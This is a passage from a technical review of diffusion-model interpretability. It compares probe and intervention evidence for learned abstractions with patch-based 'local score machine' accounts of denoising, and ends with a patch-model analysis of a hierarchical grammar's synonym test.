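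Across 1,855 such changes, the median outline score between the shifted outline and the new image was 0.69. Without an intervention it was 0.46, because the shifted outline still overlapped the original object. The same method with depth maps reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. The researchers also inserted a second object and made it appear farther away by changing its depth in the activations, but they only tested this on selected examples.

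The objects moved in the images as well as in the probe's output, so the activations the probe reads, or others closely tied to them, affect the layout. They do so only at the start of generation. Chen and colleagues intervened in the first five steps for outlines and the first three for depth, and found that late changes couldn't effectively move the object.

However, their method changes whichever activations alter the probe's estimate, and these may include ones for edges, blur or texture that usually accompany nearby objects. The output would then have a different layout even if the network had no separate variable for depth. TRACER and MiDaS also supplied both the training labels and the final measurements, so any cue that misleads them could affect both.

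Meng and colleagues found a case in which a probe score improved while denoising got worse. When they set some outputs to zero in the early layers of a diffusion transformer, its prediction error rose from 0.385 to 0.418, but matching object parts between photographs became more accurate. The early layers had apparently been storing information that the network needed later but that interfered with matching. Zeroing outputs in the layers where the signal for object parts forms raised the error to 0.426 and made matching worse. Those layers clearly matter for denoising, but the test can't show which part of their contribution the network needed, because zeroing their outputs removes all of it.

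Work on text diffusion has the same difficulty. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed blocks of layers from LLaDA. Without its first four layers, the model solved none of ten mathematics problems, while the intact model solved seven. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used causal tracing, a more selective method that measures how activations at particular words and layers affect the answer to a factual question. In both LLaDA and Dream, activations at the subject of the question mattered most in early layers, and activations at the blank to be filled mattered most near the output. This shows where the models use facts, but doesn't test whether they treat different wordings of the same fact alike.

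An intervention during image generation could test both whether the model uses its depth representation and whether that representation is invariant to appearance. Researchers could find the activations that a depth probe reads and copy them between two scenes with the same layout but different objects and colours. If those activations represent depth and little else, the generated image should hardly change. Copying them from a scene with a different layout should rearrange the picture without bringing over that scene's colours or textures.

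## How much local statistics explain

Probes and the synonym test look for abstractions inside a trained network. Researchers can also test the surface-statistics view by building a denoiser that has no learned variables, only stored pieces of training images, and measuring how much of a trained network's output it reproduces. For small convolutional networks on small images, this denoiser reproduces most of the output.

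### A denoiser made of training patches

For a finite training set, the exact denoiser outputs a weighted average of the training images. As the noise falls, one image gets nearly all the weight, and the sampler ends on a copy of it. A diffusion model that produces new images must therefore differ from this denoiser.

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, traced the deviation to two properties of convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels, and the network applies the same weights at every position. They derived the best possible denoiser under the first restriction alone, which they call the local score machine. It treats each pixel of a noisy image as follows:

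1. Take the square patch of the noisy image centred on that pixel.
2. Compare it with the patch at the same place in every training image, shrunk by the factor √α(t). Call the sum of squared differences D.
3. Give each training patch the weight exp(−D / (2(1 − α(t)))), and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Average the centre pixels of the training patches with these weights. The result is the estimate of the clean pixel.

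The sampler then uses these estimates in place of a network's. The machine has no training phase or hidden layers, and its only internal quantities are the weights on stored patches.

Adding the second restriction lets a patch match training patches from anywhere in an image. But most convolutional networks pad the image's edges with zeros, which lets them detect a nearby edge. A third version of the machine therefore matches patches near an edge only with training patches at the same distance from that edge.

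Distant pixels can come from different training images, which makes the output a mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the sampler converges, every pixel equals the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. With one black and one white training image and 3 × 3 patches, the exact denoiser can produce only those two images, but the local machine can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with image size, so the local machine can make many new images without any variable that represents their content.

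### Agreement with trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained a small ResNet and a small U-Net without attention layers on four datasets of images no larger than 32 × 32 pixels. They started each network and the matching machine from the same noise and compared the two finished images, using 100 noise samples per comparison. They scored each pair by r², the share of the variation among one image's pixels that the other accounts for. As a baseline, they also scored the exact denoiser, which can only copy training images.

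| Images | ResNet: patches | ResNet: copying | U-Net: patches | U-Net: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

These values are medians. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.90 for the ResNet on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The machine also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Near the end of generation, its patches are less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture becomes a leg without any information about how many legs are already there.

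The researchers chose the patch size for each step by comparing the network's noise estimate with the machine's estimates at a range of patch sizes, then taking the median best-matching size over many samples. The best patches were wide at high noise and shrank to 3 × 3 by the end. One number per step can't encode the content of an image, so this fitting doesn't account for the agreement between the machine and the network. But the theory doesn't predict the sizes or explain why a network that could use more of the image stops doing so.

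Each of the ResNet's output pixels depends on at most 17 × 17 input pixels, so at any single step no output can depend on a variable that summarises the whole image. For this network, the finding does conflict with abstraction at the level of whole objects. The U-Net could use the entire image, which makes its scores of about 0.9 better evidence for the surface-statistics view. On CelebA, the U-Net did use some wider information. The machine that matches patches only at the same position predicted its output better there (0.90 against 0.85), so the network apparently used each pixel's position in the face.

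I would not read an r² of 0.9 as "90% of what the network knows", however.

Copying a training image already scores between 0.41 and 0.80, because broad areas of light and dark account for much of the variation among pixels. A missing arm or a misplaced eye changes few pixels and barely lowers the score. On CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, both the networks and the machine received the image's class as an input, so neither had to choose a class, which is the decision that depends most on the whole picture.

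Attention layers aren't local, which violates the machine's central assumption. On a pretrained U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copying. In the largest group of samples, the network's image resembled the machine's mosaic but contained a recognisable object, often with a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli describe attention as carving the object out of the mosaic. Their theory doesn't explain this step, which is where a variable for the object would be useful.

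Even a perfect match would not show which variables the network uses internally, just as it did not for the transformers that matched belief propagation. The machine searches every stored patch at every step. A network has to compute a similar function with a limited number of weights, and it may well need learned features to do so. High agreement is therefore compatible with variables for edges, textures and small parts, but it conflicts with the idea that these small networks use variables for large parts to coordinate a whole scene.

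### Where the patch sizes come from

Locality also appears in networks that don't have it built in. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared four networks trained on CIFAR-10, two of them transformers, with the exact denoiser for the training set. All four came close to the exact denoiser at low and high noise, but deviated from it in similar ways at intermediate noise.

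Niedoba and colleagues then measured how strongly one output pixel of a U-Net responds to small changes in each input pixel. A 3 × 3 patch accounted for half of the total response when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.03, and a 13 × 13 patch did so at a standard deviation of 30. These results are averaged over inputs, so a distant region that strongly affects the output for only a few inputs would barely affect this average. They also built a patch denoiser, which estimates whole patches and averages them where they overlap. Its outputs were closer to the networks' outputs than the exact denoiser's were.

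*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) puts these methods into one framework. A weight q_i determines how much a mismatch at pixel i counts when the denoiser compares the noisy image with a training image. A square patch sets q_i to 1 inside the square and 0 outside. Lukoianov and colleagues instead choose the pixels using the data's covariance, which measures how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Niedoba and colleagues let the weights take any positive value and fitted them to a trained network, which reduced the error of all three methods they tried. Square patches improved most, probably because the patches derived from the data were already closer to the best shape. The fitted weights predict networks better but explain less, because they were learned from the network under study.

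Another theory derives a limit on patch size from the amount of training data. A patch denoiser copies its training data when a noisy patch is enough to identify the training image it came from. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) show in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* that this happens when the mutual information between the noisy patch and the image exceeds ln P, where P is the number of training images. With 50,000 images, the threshold is 10.8 nats (about 15.6 bits). A patch contains more information about the image as the noise falls, so it has to shrink to stay below the threshold.

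In photographs, the power at spatial frequency k falls roughly as k^(−2−ε), with ε between 0.1 and 0.3. Under the theory, the data a patch denoiser needs to avoid copying then grows exponentially in W^ε, where W is the width of the image. With ε = 0.2, W^ε only doubles, from 2 to 4, when the width increases from 32 to 1,024 pixels. Local denoising can therefore scale to large photographs without an impossible amount of data, which makes the surface-statistics view more plausible for them.

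Hunt and colleagues compared patch denoisers with U-Nets that have attention and with diffusion transformers. Agreement peaked at an r² of about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the training data, then slowly declined. Local statistics therefore describe even these flexible networks well for a time. The later decline might come from long-range structure or from the start of memorization, but r² alone isn't enough to tell which.

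### Simple statistics come first

Substitute datasets can show when in training a network begins to use more than the simplest statistics. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. During training, they also tested it on images drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which contain no objects but have the same mean brightness at each pixel and the same covariance between each pair of pixels as the photographs.

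For about the first 1,000 training steps, the U-Net denoised the photographs and the substitutes equally well, so it couldn't yet have been using anything that only the photographs contain. After that, its error on the photographs fell below its error on the substitutes. The same sequence occurred on CelebA.

The paper explains the delay with artificial data in d dimensions. One direction differs from the rest by its larger variance, and another only by the shape of its distribution, which pairwise correlations don't reveal. A very simple denoiser needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d to find the first direction, and at least on the order of d³ to find the second. For d = 1,024, the number of pixels in a 32 × 32 greyscale image, that is about a thousand examples versus a billion, ignoring constants. If the hidden variables behind the two directions are correlated, the denoiser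 can also find the second with a number of examples proportional to d, because learning the first direction helps it find the second.

A network that learns abstractions could also learn in this order. The context vectors that identify synonyms in the RHM measure how a whole tuple correlates with another token, so they are higher-order statistics, which a network would learn in the later phase. But a local feature such as an edge in a photograph is also a higher-order statistic, so the test shows when a network learns more than pairwise pixel statistics, but not whether it then learns variables for parts.

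The word "hierarchical" can mislead here because *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) uses it for data in which a few directions carry most of the variance, with no hidden symbols. Merger and Goldt studied linear denoisers, which can use only the mean and covariance, and found that U-Nets outperform them when the training set is large.

### Rules between distant features

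A network that has variables for the parts of a scene should be able to keep those parts consistent with one another. Han, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* after noticing wrong shadows and mirror reflections in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1 Dev. They trained diffusion models on simple synthetic images that always obey an exact rule, which implies a coarse one.

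| Image | Coarse rule | Exact rule | Samples with missing parts | Coarse violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow on opposite sides | Sun, pole top and shadow tip in line | 30% | 1 |
| Two rectangles | Nearer one longer | Lengths fixed by distances | 40% | 0 |
| Two touching circles | Different radii | Radii in the ratio √2 | 42% | 0 |
| Two squares | Upper one smaller | Sides in the ratio 1.5 | 25% | 0 |

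The main experiments used U-Nets, 2,000 to 4,000 training images per task, and 2,000 generated samples. Among samples with all their parts, the coarse rules almost always held. The exact rules held only loosely, and the measured lengths scattered around a different line from the one the rule specified. The conclusion was the same with larger training sets, higher resolution and transformer denoisers.

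Patches that shrink as noise falls would produce this pattern. At high noise, a denoiser with wide patches can put the sun and the shadow on opposite sides, but when it later fixes the exact position of the shadow's tip, its patches may be too small to include the sun. This is an inference from the patch models, and Han and colleagues didn't test it.

They offer a different explanation. They prove that a two-layer network trained on the denoising loss keeps at least a constant error in the score when a rule links the sizes of the signals in different image patches. They conclude that the loss itself is incompatible with learning exact rules, but this doesn't follow from the proof, because the exact denoiser minimises the same loss and a sampler that uses it obeys every rule in the data. The persistent error must therefore depend on the two-layer network and how it learns. The proof doesn't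 cover deep networks such as the U-Net that learned the RHM's rules.

These rules also require numerical precision, which the RHM doesn't. An RHM rule is categorical, so a slightly inaccurate code for a symbol can still select the right tuple. A shadow has to be the right length, and in an image 32 pixels wide, one pixel is 3% of the width. The failures conflict with the claim that diffusion models have learned the exact geometry of their images, but the models may still have rough variables for the height of the sun and the length of the shadow.

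Han and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish images that obey the exact rule from images that obey only the coarse one, and used it to steer generation. This improved rule-following only to a limited extent, because the classifier had trouble detecting the small differences between the two kinds of image.

### Where local denoising breaks down

A patch denoiser can only be accurate if distant pixels add little information to what nearby pixels provide. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, examined when that condition fails. They divide an image into a small patch A, a ring B around it, and the rest of the image, C. The conditional mutual information I(A; C | B) measures how much information C adds about A once B is known. If it is near zero, A can be denoised accurately without C. It can rise as noise is added, because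 noise in the ring hides information that is still present in the rest of the image.

They started from an earlier experiment on two large image generators, which found that local denoising fails at about the same noise levels at which the model chooses a class. Their explanation is that the class is a common cause. If one half of an animal has stripes, the other half probably does too, because both belong to a zebra. Written out, the assumption is

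I(A; C | B, S) ≤ (1 − α) · I(A; C | B)

where S is the class and α is a positive constant. Knowing the class must remove at least a share α of the need for distant context, at every noise level.

Under this assumption, they prove that the range of noise levels where local denoising fails lies inside the range where the class is uncertain. The outer range begins when the ring starts to lose information about the class and ends when the whole image has lost nearly all of it. It may start earlier and end later than the inner range. Its threshold is also smaller by the factor α, so a small α makes the outer range wide and the result weak.

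As images grow, the two ranges shrink to the same point, pure noise, under further conditions that require the classes to become ever easier to tell apart. In the RHM, the class transition stays at an intermediate noise level however deep the tree is, so this limit doesn't describe that transition.

Liu and colleagues tested the assumption indirectly by measuring how much Stable Diffusion 3's predictions changed when they cut off distant context. A five-word description of the scene reduced this change by 20.7%, and descriptions of 35 to 39 words reduced it by 24.4%. These reductions are consistent with a common cause, but more than three quarters of the dependence on distant context remained.

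In the 24-string grammar, the root doesn't act as a common cause. Let A be the first token, B the second and C the last two. Without noise, I(A; C | B) is half a bit. If B is 1, the left pair is 01 or 21, and half of the time the right pair determines which. Knowing the root determines the left pair in half of the cases, but in the other half the root is 0 and the right pair then provides a full bit. The average is still half a bit, so α would have to be 0. The dependence disappears if the level-1 symbols are used as the labels, so the variables that explain distant context in this grammar are below the class.

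The breakdown of local denoising is therefore evidence against a purely local account at some noise levels, where an accurate denoiser has to combine information from distant regions. It doesn't show how a network combines that information. The network could use a variable for "zebra", or it could compare the input with whole stored images.

### A patch model on the synonym test

The RHM allows a sharper comparison because we can work out what a patch model would do on RHM data. The RHM equivalent of the local score machine compares a window of noisy tokens with the same window in every training string. It weights each string by the probability that adding noise to that string would produce the observed window. This model has no layers, so the synonym test has to use these weights in place of activations.

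A model that sees only a window shorter than a rule's span can't guarantee that its output follows the rule. Suppose the training set contains all 24 strings of the small grammar, and each token's window includes one neighbour on either side. The string 0110 is invalid, but its first three tokens also begin the valid string 0112, and its last three also end the valid string 2110. Every window has an exact match in the training set, so nothing in the windows would lead the model to change a token once the noise is low. The same is true of all 12 strings that break only the root's rule.

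A window covering the whole span can enforce the rule, but it treats every spelling as a separate case. For the 32-token grammar, the table compares the number of valid blocks such a window must recognise with the formula for the U-Net's training set. The last column gives the approximate score of the patch weights on clean strings when the training data contain every block. A level-1 redraw leaves a window of n pairs unchanged with probability 3^(−n), so the score is (1 − 3^(−n)) / (1 − 1/N), where N is the number of blocks.

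| Rule level | Window | Valid blocks | Training strings for the U-Net | S_1 of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 tokens | 48 | 48 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 4 tokens | 432 | 432 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 8 tokens | 34,992 | 1,296 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 16 tokens | about 230 million | 3,888 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 32 tokens | about 10^16 | 11,664 | 1.00 |

The numbers are the same at the first two levels, so learning those rules from little data is not evidence of abstraction here. The numbers diverge quickly from the third level up. Collecting blocks from every position in a string would help the patch model by a factor of 4 at level 3 and a factor of 2 at level 4, but would not help at level 5.

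The U-Net's deeper encoder blocks, which cover more tokens, became less sensitive to respelling, whereas the patch model's weights become more sensitive as its window grows. This is because a longer window has more spellings.

A patch model with enough data, using only a table of examples, would pass the test at level 1 if the test measured its predictions. When the third token is blank, it gives the same probabilities after 01 as after 10, since both pairs have the same context vector. To pass at level 4 in the larger grammar, it would need examples of most spellings of each level-4 symbol, but even a million training strings contain less than 1% of the possible halves. For nearly every respelled half, it would have to rely on training strings that share some of that half's tokens, regardless of which hidden symbol those tokens spell. A patch model therefore can't reproduce the U-Net's loss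 of sensitivity to level-4 synonyms within that amount of data.

A patch model might avoid this problem by using wide windows only at high noise, as the image models do. This works for photographs because their broad layout survives noise as areas of light and dark. The spellings of an RHM symbol share no average that could survive in the same way, so a wide window at high noise would pick up the weak correlations between distant tokens but probably not the rule behind them. This could be tested directly by running a patch model on the U-Net's training sets, with the best window at each noise level. Its samples should follow the rules of levels 1 and 2 about as often as the U-Net's do, but follow the rules from level 3 up less often.
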